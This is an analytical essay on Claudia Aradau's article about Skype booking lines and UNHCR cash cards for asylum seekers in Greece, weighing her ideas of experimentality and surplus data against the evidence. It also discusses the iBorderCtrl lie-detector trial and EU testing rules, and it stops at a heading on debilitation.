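# Claudia Aradau on experimentality, surplus data and debilitation in border zones

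## The article and the Greek asylum system it studies

"Experimentality, Surplus Data and the Politics of Debilitation in Borderzones" is an article by Claudia Aradau, professor of international politics at King's College London. It is about the digital devices that state and non-state bodies have introduced for asylum seekers in Greece since 2015, including a Skype line for booking appointments, mobile apps and cash cards. Aradau argues that these devices have become a way of governing by experiment, which she calls experimentality. In her account, authorities introduce a device into people's lives, often despite intense criticism, and the relations between migrants and the state break down and re-form around it.

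Aradau makes two claims about how the devices affect migrants. The first is that the devices rearrange migrants' insecurity without relieving it, which wears them down (Aradau's term is debilitation) and brings them no closer to asylum. The second concerns "surplus data". When people use a device for their own purposes, they also produce data for exchange, beyond what the authority needs for its task, and these data tie their lives into the business of digital platforms. All this happens in what Aradau calls borderzones, places where authorities exercise border control and migrants contest it. A borderzone, such as an asylum office in Athens, may be far from any border line.

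The article appeared online in 2020, the year given in *Enacting border security in the digital age*, a publication list in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. It was printed in 2022 in *Geopolitics* 27(1), pages 26 to 46, as part of "Data Matters", a special issue about data in the government of borders and migration. Matthias Leese, Simon Noori and Stephan Scheel edited the issue. Other contributors wrote about fingerprints and the linking of EU databases, while Aradau mainly examines more mundane technologies, consumer software and payment cards, of a kind also used outside border control. Her argument therefore does not depend on the usual worries about biometric systems, such as false matches or the long storage of fingerprints, and evidence about those systems does little to confirm or refute it.

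Aradau's notes cite legal and policy texts, reports by the Greek Council for Refugees (a legal-aid organisation) and *No End in Sight*, a 2019 report on access to asylum. For apps she draws on the "walkthrough" method, in which the researcher downloads an app and works through its menus and buttons as a user might. A walkthrough is good evidence of what an app offers and asks for, but it cannot show how many asylum seekers ever opened the app or what a company later did with the data.

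### The SECURITY FLOWS project

The article came out of SECURITY FLOWS, a project that Aradau leads with a grant from the European Research Council. Her King's College London staff page, *Professor Claudia Aradau*, dates the grant to 2019–2024, though the project's last reporting period ran to 31 May 2025. The project studies datafication, the turning of people's lives and movements into digital data that authorities can store, share and analyse. CORDIS's *Data-driven border security* describes its method as "following the data" along Mediterranean migration routes to learn where data move easily and where they get stuck.

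The team followed data through France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They interviewed border authorities, lawyers, NGOs and migrants, accompanied lawyers and NGO staff at work, and read court cases and training materials. They questioned the belief that sharing more data gives border authorities better intelligence and that artificial intelligence speeds up processing it. In CORDIS's *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, Aradau reports that the team found gaps, interruptions and failures. Often nobody had collected the data, or those who had did not share them, or the recipients could not read them. Some records existed only on paper. National authorities sometimes recorded fingerprints separately in their own databases and in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum.

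The project's final account, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, adds that digital technologies at borders can hinder access to rights and information, and that migrants themselves have to do "invisible data work", which means gathering, managing and presenting data, often without the tools for it. The project's summaries of its own qualitative research give no counts, but they make a good case that border data are patchier than officials suppose. They do not settle whether borders would be less secure with less data. The article was already online in 2020, so these later findings cannot serve as evidence for it.

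### Islands and mainland

On 18 March 2016, the EU and Turkey agreed a joint statement under which Turkey would take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands. Greece overhauled its asylum law in the following months, and from then on the asylum procedure a person went through depended largely on where they had entered the country. The fullest description of the system for the period of Aradau's article is AIDA (2020), the Asylum Information Database's report on Greece, written by the Greek Council for Refugees.

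Anyone who reached the eastern Aegean islands after 20 March 2016 fell under a fast-track border procedure. The authorities registered new arrivals in the "hotspots", reception centres on Lesvos, Chios, Samos, Leros and Kos, and barred them from leaving the island while their claims were open. Staff of the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), an EU agency, could conduct the interviews. For Syrians, officials first assessed whether Turkey was a "safe third country". If it was, Greece did not have to examine the claim itself. A rejected applicant had 10 days to appeal, compared with 30 in the regular procedure. People the authorities classed as vulnerable could move to the regular procedure.

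The statement did not cover people who crossed the land border with Turkey at the Evros river. They and others on the mainland came under the regular procedure, which has no island restriction and no test of whether Turkey is safe. The difficulty on the mainland was getting a claim registered in the first place. On the islands the state took new arrivals straight to a reception centre, but a person living in Athens or Thessaloniki usually had to reach the Asylum Service on their own initiative. People on the mainland lodged 37,708 of the 77,287 applications that Greece registered in 2019.

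### Pre-registration by Skype

The Asylum Service opened its Skype system as a pilot in August 2014, before the large arrivals of 2015. AIDA also dates the system to 2014, although Aradau's abstract lists Skype first among the devices introduced since 2015. The service was barely a year old and short of staff. It estimated that 200 to 250 people queued every day at its office for Attica, the region around Athens, but the office could register about 150 claims a week. Some people came back as many as 30 times. The pilot let people book an appointment by Skype on one day a week, at first in English, French and Arabic. By 17 October 2014 it had produced 215 appointments.

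Pre-registration here means that booking, which comes before the claim exists in law. Greek law counts a claim as lodged only after "full registration", which the applicant must normally attend in person. Applicants whose language had a Skype line needed a Skype appointment first.

Consider a Farsi speaker in Athens. The first task was to find the right account and the right hour, since each language had its own line and each line opened at set times for particular offices. The Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum's *Schedule for the registration of requests for international protection* (2022) shows how narrow the opening could be. In April 2022 the Farsi line for the Attica office was open on Thursdays from 10:00 to 10:30, and at no other time in the week. Arabic speakers had an hour on Monday mornings for the same office, plus an hour on Wednesdays for a special Syrian procedure. The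 timetable also gives slots to Turkish and Spanish, yet the list of Skype addresses beneath it has none for either language. (This was a late stage of the system. A guide for refugees by Refugee.info, from about the end of 2021, describes Skype registration as open only to people applying for a second time.)

Searching for the Asylum Service's Skype account was also risky. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, warned in *Applying for asylum* that impostors had set up fake accounts in the service's name, and reminded readers that the real service was free.

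To make the call, a person needed an internet connection and a phone or computer with a camera. They rang until somebody answered or the slot ended. Since January 2019 the lines for Attica had been open for 22 hours a week across all languages. Two Asylum Service employees and an interpreter ran the system for six hours a day. The official who answered asked for the caller's name, nationality, location, phone number, date of birth and both parents' names. The caller received a six-digit number and, later, a date.

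Estimates differ on how long applicants then waited for full registration. The Asylum Service gave an average of 44 days from fixing the appointment in 2019, down from the 81 days that ECRE, the European Council on Refugees and Exiles, reported for 2017. But UNHCR estimated in May 2019 that registration took three to four months on average at the Attica and Thessaloniki offices, after one to two months spent trying to get through. The estimates may differ partly because they average over different offices and months. The official figure also excludes the time applicants spent trying to get through on Skype.

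During these weeks applicants had no papers. In 2019 the Asylum Service issued nothing to confirm a Skype booking, so people stopped by the police could not prove that they had contacted the service, and the Greek Council for Refugees met people in detention for this reason. The service withheld confirmation because, according to its director, Maria Stavropoulou, in 2014, people had passed on the appointment slips that police handed out under the old system or sold them on the black market. Some form of pre-registration document existed by 2022, when the Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum told applicants that officials would take their fingerprints if they came to collect it before the registration date.

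On the day, the applicant went to the regional office at 7 a.m. After full registration, they received an asylum seeker's card, which under the law in force from January 2020 was normally valid for six months and renewable. Most people register mainly to get this card, because it makes their residence legal and gives them access to health care and schooling.

Some asylum seekers did not have to use the general Skype line. Unaccompanied minors and people with serious illnesses could have other routes, and people in detention told the police that they wished to apply. Around Thessaloniki, a pilot project let camp residents tell reception staff on site, though they too waited three to six months or longer. Syrians who had entered before the 2016 statement or over the land border had a fast-track procedure with its own Skype line. When Aradau was writing, Turkish citizens left a phone number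 with the Attica office, and she cites *No End in Sight*, which found that their interviews were scheduled for as late as 2025. Everyone else called on Skype until an online booking platform replaced it, in July 2022 according to the Greek Council for Refugees' *Registration of the asylum application* (2026).

### The official case for the devices

When officials chose Skype, people were crowding outside an office that could not serve most of them, and refugee organisations welcomed the pilot in principle. An appointment spares families repeated journeys and nights on the pavement. It also lets the office match callers to the interpreters available that day.

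The agencies returned to this reasoning after the emergency of 2016, when Greece, UNHCR and EASO ran a mass pre-registration in temporary centres on the mainland from 8 June to the end of July. Their joint press release, EASO's *End of large scale pre-registration on mainland Greece* (2016), directed those who had missed it to book "preferably" through Skype. The agencies reasoned that most people who wanted to pre-register had now done so, and the Skype line should therefore work more efficiently. UNHCR's help page, *If you arrived in Greece before the 20th March 2016*, gave the same instruction. The argument is sound if demand had fallen permanently, but the press release gives only an expectation, with no target for judging later whether the line was working. It also shows that the agencies had another model available, because the mass exercise gave thousands of people asylum seeker cards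 at the pre-registration stage, while a Skype booking gave them no document to carry.

The other administrative argument is remote access. Before the service had offices across the country, an applicant in Crete or Thrace might have to travel to Athens just to ask for a date, and a call was cheaper than the journey. A July 2020 notice from the Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum (2021) also allowed people to submit the application itself electronically if the Asylum Service had pre-registered them by Skype, or if the police or the reception service had pre-registered them. In the first summer of the pandemic, this had some value on health grounds alone.

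UNHCR ran cash assistance in Greece with EU money. The case for cash cards is that they let asylum seekers decide what their households need, which food parcels and canteens do not. *Biopolitics multiple*, an article Aradau wrote with Martina Tazzioli of Goldsmiths, University of London, presents the promoters' case in terms of mobility, flexibility and dignity. These benefits matter to someone who has spent months queuing in a camp, and a critic of the cards has to explain what outweighs them.

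## Whether digital devices at the border are experiments

The Asylum Service called its Skype line a pilot, so in one sense the authorities themselves described it as an experiment. Aradau makes the more specific argument that in borderzones experimenting has become a "rationality of governing", a settled way of thinking about how to manage people. She takes the term experimentality from research on clinical trials, which differ a good deal from a Skype line in Athens.

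### Drug trials, HIV treatment and family planning

The anthropologist Adriana Petryna used the term "experimentality" in a study of the clinical trials industry. People in North America and Europe have become reluctant to take part in drug trials, so the contractors that run them look for patients elsewhere. According to Rottenburg's *On Social and Public Experimentation* (2010), they want a country with enough clinics and paperwork to run a trial, patients whose poverty makes them willing, local researchers who need the income, and laws that are predictable but not strict. Petryna calls the way of working that keeps this market going experimentality. In an interview with Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, she said that about 40 percent of trials took place in new areas in 2005, up from 10 percent in 1991.

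Vinh-Kim Nguyen, a physician and anthropologist, extended the idea from testing drugs to treating whole populations. Nguyen studied mass HIV programmes in Africa, where NGOs, American universities and European hospitals ran treatment as an emergency response. Evidence that a programme works normally comes before the programme, but these organisations started with what they had and gathered evidence as they went, under headings such as "lessons learned". Nguyen worries that such evidence validates itself. An organisation enrols patients, reports that the intervention worked, and uses the report to justify the next intervention elsewhere.

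The third source is probably Michelle Murphy, who works in feminist science and technology studies. Murphy's *The Economization of Life* (2017) describes the family planning projects that foreign experts brought to Bangladesh in the 1970s. According to Society and Space's review *The Economization of Life by Michelle Murphy*, the surveys in these projects rearranged people's attitudes while measuring them. They also produced an enormous amount of data, which mainly strengthened the network of experts who had asked for it. Murphy does not reject experiments as such. *Review of The Economization of Life by Michelle Murphy*, in the journal *Wagadu*, singles out a hopeful chapter on what experimenting "otherwise" might look like.

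Aradau's abstract credits the anthropology of globalised clinical trials and feminist science studies, but names no scholars. The first field almost certainly includes Petryna, and very likely Nguyen. Mollen's review of *The Global Lab*, Adam Moe Fejerskov's book about experiments in the Global South, places all three in a single debate about "government-by-experiment". Including Murphy is an inference from how closely the ideas match. A survey that rearranges the people it measures is much closer to Aradau's argument than a drug trial is.

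### From the queue to the next device

Aradau claims that experimentality makes social relations "continuously decomposable and recomposable", so that once relations have re-formed around one device, another arrives. For the Skype line, the sequence would run roughly as follows, though the details are reconstructed from the history of the Greek system.

Before the pilot, applicants queued at the Attica office. They could see who was ahead of them, and lawyers and journalists could see the crowd. Once bookings moved to Skype, a place in the queue no longer counted. Applicants now called separately, and none of them could tell how many others were calling at the same time.

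Applicants' access to officials then came to depend on their language and equipment. Two people who had crossed the border together might now have to try to reach an official at different hours of the week, because one spoke Arabic and the other Farsi. Someone without a working phone needed to borrow one from a friend or an NGO. Further devices and procedures followed, including the mass pre-registration of 2016, electronic submission in 2020 and the online booking platform of 2022, and each again changed what an applicant had to do to reach an official.

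This fits the history reasonably well, except for the word "continuously". The Skype line lasted almost eight years, long enough for most people to call it an institution. Aradau could reply, correctly, that the service kept changing the line's hours and that every new timetable changed who could get through. But if a change of opening hours is enough to recompose social relations, then experimentality also describes most public offices most of the time.

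### An experiment without a protocol

Aradau calls this kind of trial an "experiment without protocol", a phrase that came from Sarah Perret, a researcher on the SECURITY FLOWS project. Before enrolling anyone in a clinical trial, researchers write a protocol that states the hypothesis, how patients will consent, who will be in the comparison group, and when the trial must stop. They are also expected to publish what they find.

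The official case for remote booking gave the Skype line a hypothesis of sorts. But the service set no known target for how much shorter the queue should become, or by when. There was also no consent, since refusing the call would have left most applicants with no asylum claim.

Not everyone had to go through Skype, so an evaluator could have compared how long each route took and how many people gave up. The comparison would have been rough, because the groups differed in nationality and housing, but better than none. There is no sign that the authorities set the routes up with a comparison in mind.

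There is also no sign of a stopping rule, and the pilot went on until another system replaced it. The service's published figures covered only people who got through. They left out the people who mattered most, as a drug company would if it reported only on patients who finished the course.

The sociologists Marres and McGoey argue that being able to identify and affirm failure is critical to how liberal democracies use experiments. By that standard the Skype line was a very poor experiment, because nobody had said what would count as failure. UNHCR's 2019 estimate of the time people spent trying to get through could reflect badly on the service, but it could not show that the pilot had failed by its own standards.

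The Greek case also differs from Nguyen's in its lack of records. The HIV programmes counted their patients closely, even if the counting was self-serving, whereas the published Skype figures leave out the callers who never reached anyone. The Skype line therefore produced little of the self-validating knowledge that Nguyen describes, and "experiment" has to be understood in a weaker sense here than in the work Aradau draws on.

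### Machold's doubts about the laboratory

Many critics of border control call places like Greece laboratories. Rhys Machold, who works on policing and security, has questioned a similar claim about Israel, that it uses Palestinian territory as a laboratory for weapons and methods of control, which it then exports. In *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018), Machold grants that the claim offers powerful insights, but argues that it has analytical limits and that repeating it reinforces misleading ideas at the core of Israel's own project. Shir Hever, in a review of Machold's later book, puts the point more bluntly, saying that activists who speak of a laboratory repeat the advertising of arms companies, which call their products "battle-proven". Machold had interviewed representatives of these companies, so the objection rests on some knowledge of how they sell.

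The point also applies fairly easily to Greece. Calling the Attica office a laboratory implies that someone there is designing, observing and learning. That description would please a company that sells border technology, but it hardly fits a short-staffed office answering Skype calls.

Aradau replies in a note that she reads Machold as wanting to rebuild the concept of the laboratory with the help of science and technology studies rather than discard it, and she observes that critical scholars of borders have begun to do the same. This is a fair reading of the 2018 article, which sets out to "re-assemble" the laboratory as a critical concept, but it fits his later work less well. In *Fabricating Homeland Security* (2024), Machold moves from the idea of the laboratory to that of the factory, arguing that security companies manufacture security, or the illusion of it, more than they test it.

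Machold's objection is stronger against some claims than others. Aradau and Tazzioli call migration a "site of experimentation" because authorities also use some of the technologies for controlling migrants in other fields. That claim requires evidence that the technologies moved from migration control to those fields, and Machold is right to press for it. Skype moved in the opposite direction, from homes and offices into the asylum system. But Aradau's claim about experimentality concerns how a device affects relations in the place where officials introduce it. It does not depend on the device later being used elsewhere, so Machold's argument leaves it largely unaffected.

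### Consent, safeguards and moratoria

Other critics accept that these are experiments and want them run properly or stopped. In *Do No Harm* (2017), Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald make this argument about humanitarian work, using biometrics, data modelling and cargo drones as examples. They distinguish managing a risk from introducing one. An aid agency in a war zone cannot avoid risk, but an agency that brings an untested database into a refugee camp adds a new danger. They point out that medicine has rules for this situation and that aid agencies have been slow to develop their own.

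Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, extends the argument to border control. *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020), based partly on interviews with people on the move, describes how states try out surveillance and automated decision-making on migrants, who have few ways to complain. Molnar wants governments to halt such projects until independent assessors have examined their effects on human rights.

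This position is attractive because it gives officials specific actions they can take, such as writing a consent form, appointing an assessor or suspending a contract. It is much less clear how a ministry should respond if it learns that it governs by experimentality.

Consent is the weak point. Fejerskov, quoted by Mollen, observes that someone who dislikes a social media company can delete the account, while refugees who must hand over their data to receive food aid cannot decline in the same way. Consent means little when the alternative is going hungry or, for a Skype caller, remaining undocumented. The caller's consent would have meant something only if the office had offered another way to apply.

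### The lie detector trial

Greece also took part in iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million EU-funded border experiment that did have a protocol. The project tested an automated lie detector on travellers, using software that scanned their faces for tiny movements its designers associated with lying. *AI Lie Detector* (Meyer, 2018) describes two stages. Before the journey, travellers uploaded their passport, visa and proof of funds, then answered questions from a computer-generated border guard. At the border, human guards checked them again using the results of the first stage.

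SecurityBrief Asia's *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018) reports a plan to familiarise guards with the system in laboratory sessions before testing it in realistic conditions. The aim was to prove that portable systems help guards identify travellers engaged in crime, which is at least a claim that a test could refute. Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* describes a six-month field test at four crossings on the borders of Hungary, Latvia and Greece with non-EU countries. An earlier version had a success rate of 76 percent in early testing. If that rate held for honest travellers, the software would wrongly flag about 240 of every 1,000.

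Travellers could refuse to take part, but The Intercept (2019) found that those who did take part did not usually learn their results. Its reporter got hers only by filing a data access request under European privacy law. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis petitioned the government to explain how the system worked, and had received no answer when Courthouse News reported on the case.

Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, went to court to make the EU agency that managed the project's grant release the project's ethical and legal assessments, among other documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It found that the agency should have released more of the general material but could withhold information specific to the project to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. The Court of Justice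 dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. Neither court decided whether the lie detector was lawful, since the case was only about access to documents.

iBorderCtrl had a stated aim, volunteers and an end date, which made it much more like an experiment than the Skype line was. But it was surprisingly hard to find out what the project's own advisers had thought of it. A protocol is of limited use to the public if a company can treat the ethical review as a trade secret.

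### EU rules on testing

The EU's AI Act now regulates trials of this sort. It treats lie detectors in migration control as high-risk, so authorities may use them under certain conditions. Anyone testing such a system on real people outside a supervised "sandbox" needs a plan approved by a national authority. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

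The Act's testing rules have two gaps. First, they waive consent in law enforcement where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does the person no harm and the tester deletes the data, and at a border the line between policing and migration control is often unclear. Second, the public cannot see the part of the EU register that lists tests in migration control. Under the Act's original timetable, the testing rules apply from 2 August 2026, although in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems.

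These rules, which lawmakers wrote with lie detectors in mind, would not have applied to the more ordinary devices at the centre of Aradau's article. Skype bookings involved an official answering a video call, and neither that nor a prepaid card is an AI system.

### Experiment or improvised administration

A sceptic can explain the Skype line without any theory of experiments, by saying that officials had too few staff and a crowd outside, so they improvised with Skype because it was free. This explains why they chose a consumer program and why nobody wrote a protocol. The sceptic also avoids crediting them with a "rationality" they may never have had.

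Improvisation is a less convincing explanation for the later years. Mollen notes that some philosophers call any new technology a social experiment when there is little operating experience to show what it will do. The Skype line met that description in 2014. By 2019 the authorities had five years of experience with it and refugee organisations had documented the blocked lines, so neither ignorance nor haste can explain why the authorities kept the line. Aradau's idea does help explain this period, since it implies that authorities will respond to a failing device with another device, and in 2022 they introduced an online platform.

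That is only modest support, because a ministry replacing a phone line in 2022 would probably have bought an online platform whether or not it thought experimentally. Tight budgets would also explain the delay, as would a government content for fewer people to apply. Telling these explanations apart would require internal papers showing what officials expected from each change and what they did when it disappointed them. On the public record, "experiment" describes the unequal position of the two sides very well, since officials could keep trying things that applicants could not refuse, but it is less useful for explaining why officials acted as they did.

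The service could, though, have written a protocol in 2014 that kept the walk-in queue open for anyone who preferred it, counted the failed calls, and promised to close the phone line after six months if, say, a third of callers could not get through. This would have been a real improvement and might have spared many people weeks of calling. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald would then have had much less to object to.

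Aradau's main objection would remain. The office could register far fewer people than were queuing, and a well-designed trial would have found the fairest way to share out the places without addressing why there were so few. The concept's origin also matters. The drug trials that Petryna studied had hypotheses, consent forms and comparison groups, and Petryna objected that people joined them because they had no other way to see a doctor.

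## Whether migrants' data produce value for companies

Aradau claims that the data produced when asylum seekers call the Asylum Service or pay with cash cards are worth something to digital platforms, and that an account based on surveillance alone is therefore incomplete. Who gains from these data, if anyone, is much less clear than in a drug trial, where a company needs the data to get its drug approved.

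Most critics of border technology have written about surveillance. They describe authorities collecting data to watch migrants and to practise "social sorting", the sociologist David Lyon's term for using data to put people into categories and treat those categories differently. For example, authorities can use a fingerprint match in Eurodac to send someone back to the country where they first registered. Aradau accepts that this happens, but argues that migrants are also subject to extraction, meaning that somebody draws value from what they do outside paid work.

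### A Skype call and a card payment

In a note to the article, Aradau applies the idea of surplus data to Skype. Greek authorities process the content of a call, but the call also produces data for exchange. She writes that these data produce surplus value.

The content of the call was the personal details that the official asked for. The call also left a record with Skype's owner, Microsoft. Aradau's note does not list what the record contained, but internet calling services normally record the account name, the time and length of each call, the type of device, and a network address that gives a rough location. They usually log unanswered calls too, so Microsoft was probably better able than the Asylum Service to count the people who never got through.

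Such records, known as metadata, can reveal a good deal. *Digital trails could endanger people receiving humanitarian aid*, a news release from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a third party could work out someone's sleep patterns, travel routines and frequent contacts from the metadata of their phone messages. Privacy International's *Practices of humanitarian sector are leaving aid recipients at risk* adds that metadata tend to get little legal protection. Microsoft could have used the call records to improve its software, or to learn about people it otherwise knew little about. It also gained users, and each new account makes a calling network slightly more useful to everyone else on it. But this gain was tiny, because Skype had tens of millions of users and asylum seekers in Greece were very few by comparison.

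Suppose a woman in Athens spends €12 in a supermarket with a UNHCR cash card. Prepaid Financial Services (PFS), the London company that supplied the cards, stores a record of the amount, time and shop with her name, phone number and asylum card number. UNHCR and the NGOs that help run the programme can see the payment in real time. Greek officials can consult UNHCR's main refugee database, Progres, but not PFS's record of payments. These details come from Tazzioli's *Extract, datafy and disrupt* (2022), which draws on interviews with the organisations involved. PFS earns a fee from the payment. In theory, it could also profit from the record, for instance by selling it to an advertiser or a lender.

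In practice most card holders withdrew the money from a cash machine and paid in notes, so the agencies could see where they withdrew it but not what they bought. To find that out, UNHCR phoned a sample of card holders every month with about 20 standard questions. *Extract, datafy and disrupt* calls this "lateral" extraction, because it depends on refugees taking part, and points out that some may have been afraid to refuse. But the answers are hard to call surplus data in Aradau's sense, since UNHCR made the calls specifically to produce data.

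### The conditions attached to the card

The cash programme was fully running by 2017, when the EU put €57.6 million into it. To qualify, a person had to have arrived in Greece after 1 January 2015, still live there, and hold a valid asylum seeker's card or police notice. Many people on the mainland therefore had to make the Skype call before they could qualify.

They also had to live where the authorities or UNHCR housed them. People who left the islands for the mainland or moved into squats lost the money. UNHCR relaxed the housing rule in 2018 to include tenants with a regular contract, and later let some people certify their own address. Every month staff checked each person's location, family situation and legal status. Payments ended 30 days after the final decision on the asylum claim, and using the card outside Greece deactivated it permanently.

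In *Refugees' subjectivities, debit cards and data circuits* (2019), Tazzioli describes watching staff register people for cash cards in Athens and on Chios. Staff looked up each person to check that they were not collecting money at two camps, which some had done because the databases were poorly linked. A man from Mali complained that he had been waiting three months for his asylum card, which he needed to get a cash card.

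This is a fairly simple form of social sorting, and it did not require studying purchases. UNHCR staff told Aradau and Tazzioli in 2018 that they did not use card data to control or watch individuals. This is the agency's own account, and UNHCR could have monitored people, since it could see withdrawals as they happened. But an officer of the International Federation of the Red Cross gave Tazzioli plausible practical reasons for not tracking people this way. People could lend each other their cards, and fingerprints identified them more reliably. NGO workers did report that people suspected of terrorism or crime might have their cards suspended. Even then, the agencies did not use the card to trace the holder.

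An authority that wants to monitor spending can design a card to do so. Germany introduced one for asylum seekers in 2023, and *Payment Cards for Asylum Seekers*, a conference abstract, describes its aim as restricting and monitoring their transactions, including cash withdrawals and online shopping. The surveillance reading explains the German card very well, and it also explains the monthly checks on the Greek card. It is less useful for explaining the Greek card's payment records, which the agencies mostly ignored.

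### Two meanings of value

Aradau and Tazzioli look for another possible explanation in the work of the political theorists Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson. Extraction usually refers to mining or drilling, but Mezzadra and Neilson widen the term to cover any case in which capital draws value from human cooperation and social life that it did not organise. A company that takes over a forest and a company that profits from conversations between friends are both extracting in this sense.

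*Biopolitics multiple* applies this to the cash card. As refugees travel and spend, they produce data that make them knowable as "temporary consumers". This knowledge is valuable to the aid agencies and to others who want to understand the same population. The agencies also gain access to payment networks that they would struggle to build themselves. Aradau and Tazzioli say explicitly that by value they do not mean profit. The other half of the article is about Calais, where the police kept migrants moving and extracted no profit from them.

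Aradau's note on surplus data, however, uses the term "surplus value". In Marx's work this is the value that workers produce beyond the cost of their wages, which the employer keeps. One objection to applying the term to Skype callers is that they have no wages and no employer. In *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), a book about government by algorithm, Aradau and Tobias Blanke of the University of Amsterdam describe the same problem for social media. In Marx's account, only labour under the command of capital produces surplus value. This assumes that workers have sold their capacity to work, which people who post on Facebook have not done.

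Some Marxists disagree, including Christian Fuchs, who argues that Facebook's users produce value just as other workers do. Feminist Marxists such as Silvia Federici argue more convincingly that capitalism has always depended on unpaid work, above all housework. Aradau and Blanke draw on this tradition when they adopt Mezzadra and Neilson's idea of extraction. Aradau's note also has a trace of it, where she says that surplus data draw attention to the "invisible labour" behind them.

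Calling the Asylum Service took a lot of labour, most of it spent redialling. A caller who got through at the first attempt left Microsoft much the same kind of record as one who tried for two months. If the data had any value, it did not depend on how hard people had worked to produce them, so a labour theory is an awkward fit.

The two texts might still be consistent if *Biopolitics multiple* is about what aid agencies gain and the note is about what platforms gain, but their claims would then need different evidence. UNHCR's surveys are enough to show that the card programme produced knowledge about refugees, but to show that it produced surplus value, someone would have to find a company that made money from the data.

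### Zuboff's behavioral surplus

Surplus data sounds a lot like "behavioral surplus", a term from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff traces it to Google, which had collected data on how people searched from the start. Google first treated these logs as waste, then used them to improve its search engine, so all the value went back to users. Later it realised that the logs could also predict what people would do, and that advertisers would pay for the predictions. *The institutionalisation of behavioural surplus* (Carrigan, 2019) describes the surplus as the data left over once a service's narrow technical needs are met, which a firm can use for commercial benefit.

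Zuboff therefore measures the surplus against what the company needs to provide its service, whereas Aradau measures it against what the authority needs for its task. In the Skype call, Microsoft needs the caller's network address to connect the call, so on Zuboff's definition the address is not surplus unless Microsoft also uses it for something else. The Asylum Service does not need the address, so for Aradau it can be surplus from the start. Aradau's concept can also cover an office that obliges people to use a company's product, while Google's users could at least try another search engine.

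Aradau and Blanke criticise Zuboff for assuming that extraction mostly works. They describe how Facebook counted a video as viewed after three seconds, while YouTube counted it after 30. Media companies invested heavily in video because of Facebook's figures, but the investment did not pay off. Advertisers sued Facebook for inflating its viewing times, and the proposed settlement in 2019 was $40 million.

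This is a good criticism, but it also applies to surplus data, probably more strongly. A Syrian man in Athens told Tazzioli that €90 a month left him little for anything beyond food and hygiene products, so advertisers are unlikely to pay much to reach him.

### Who made money

Under the programme, PFS received €6 for each new card, and UNHCR paid it a fee for each transaction. These payments were for moving money, and PFS would have earned as much if it had never looked at the records. Tazzioli considered the direct profit quite small and thought the company gained more from its "humanitarian brand", its reputation for helping refugees. That seems plausible, but a company gets this reputation by winning the contract, whatever it does with the data.

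Lending is the most specific way companies might have profited from the data. Some lenders use other data to score people who have no credit history. Tazzioli raised this as a possibility for future research, but noted that it was not directly happening in Greece. PFS had said in an interview that the great majority of card holders would never become a bank's clients. By the later article, Tazzioli had ruled out using the card data for credit scoring, because the money sat in a single wallet belonging to UNHCR, PFS's database treated card holders as case numbers within that wallet, and the asylum card number that identified them would soon expire.

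Others have worried about lenders too. ICRC's *What are metadata?* warns that if an aid agency texts people about their cash payments, the phone records could mark them as risky borrowers. Privacy International's *Companies must "do no harm" in the humanitarian sector* mentions that companies might use people's data for credit checks and advertising. These are reasonable warnings, and a sensible agency would act on them, but neither source identifies a company that profited from asylum seekers' data in Greece.

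UNHCR officers in Greece said that they had too much data and that most of it went unused. Tazzioli replies that organisations often collect data with no particular use in mind, in case it becomes valuable later. Many organisations do this, but the argument makes the claim that migrants' data produces value almost impossible to refute, because even unused data counts as potentially valuable.

The aid organisations themselves may have gained the most. For *Humanitarian frontiering*, Martin and Ruszczyk (2026) interviewed 34 people who worked on cash aid worldwide and followed 64 online events. Cash and vouchers grew from about 15 percent of humanitarian aid in 2018 to about 24 percent in 2022, and the organisations that had invested in digital platforms for delivering them ended up with more of the funding and expertise. Martin and Ruszczyk also caution that the presence of private firms does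 not by itself show where such programmes are heading. Their findings support the broad idea of value in *Biopolitics multiple* better than they support the claim about surplus value.

The evidence is even weaker for Skype. The service was free, and there is no public sign of what Microsoft did, if anything, with the records of calls to Greek asylum offices. So companies made some money from serving asylum seekers, but nobody has shown that they also made money from the data, though they could have.

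### The right to ask

An asylum seeker who wanted to know could, in principle, ask the company, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the data that an organisation holds about them. The Intercept's reporter used this right to obtain her lie detector results. Article 23 lets governments restrict the right for purposes such as public security. Aradau mentions these exceptions in another note, such as the British "immigration exemption". Hunton's *UK Court of Appeal Signals It Will Closely Scrutinize UK DPA Exemptions* explains that anyone processing data for immigration control could refuse a request if answering it would prejudice that purpose.

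Aradau writes in a note that campaigners had challenged the immigration exemption without success, which was correct at the time because the High Court had ruled against them in October 2019. But the case forced the Home Office to reveal that it used the exemption in 60 percent of immigration-related requests for data, according to Open Rights Group's *"Immigration exemption" ruled unlawful under GDPR*.

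The campaigners won in May 2021, when the Court of Appeal unanimously found that the exemption did not meet the GDPR's requirements for such restrictions. The exemption had given private bodies as well as the government a blanket power to withhold information, as Monckton Chambers' *Julianne Morrison represents appellants as Appeal Court rules immigration data protection exemption* (2021) points out. The government wrote a second version, and in December 2023 the court ruled that version unlawful too, as Monckton Chambers' *Second Court of Appeal victory in immigration exemption challenge* (2023) reports.

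PFS was a London company, so British law had some bearing on the Greek cards, although a payment firm would have struggled to argue that it was processing supermarket purchases for immigration control. A more practical obstacle for card holders was that the card carried a reference number for the family group but no individual case number, so PFS could hardly find one person's file unless UNHCR or an NGO helped.

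## Whether the devices wear asylum seekers down

Companies may have gained little from asylum seekers' data, but Aradau also claims that the devices wear down the people who have to use them. She calls this debilitation.

### Puar's concept of debilitation

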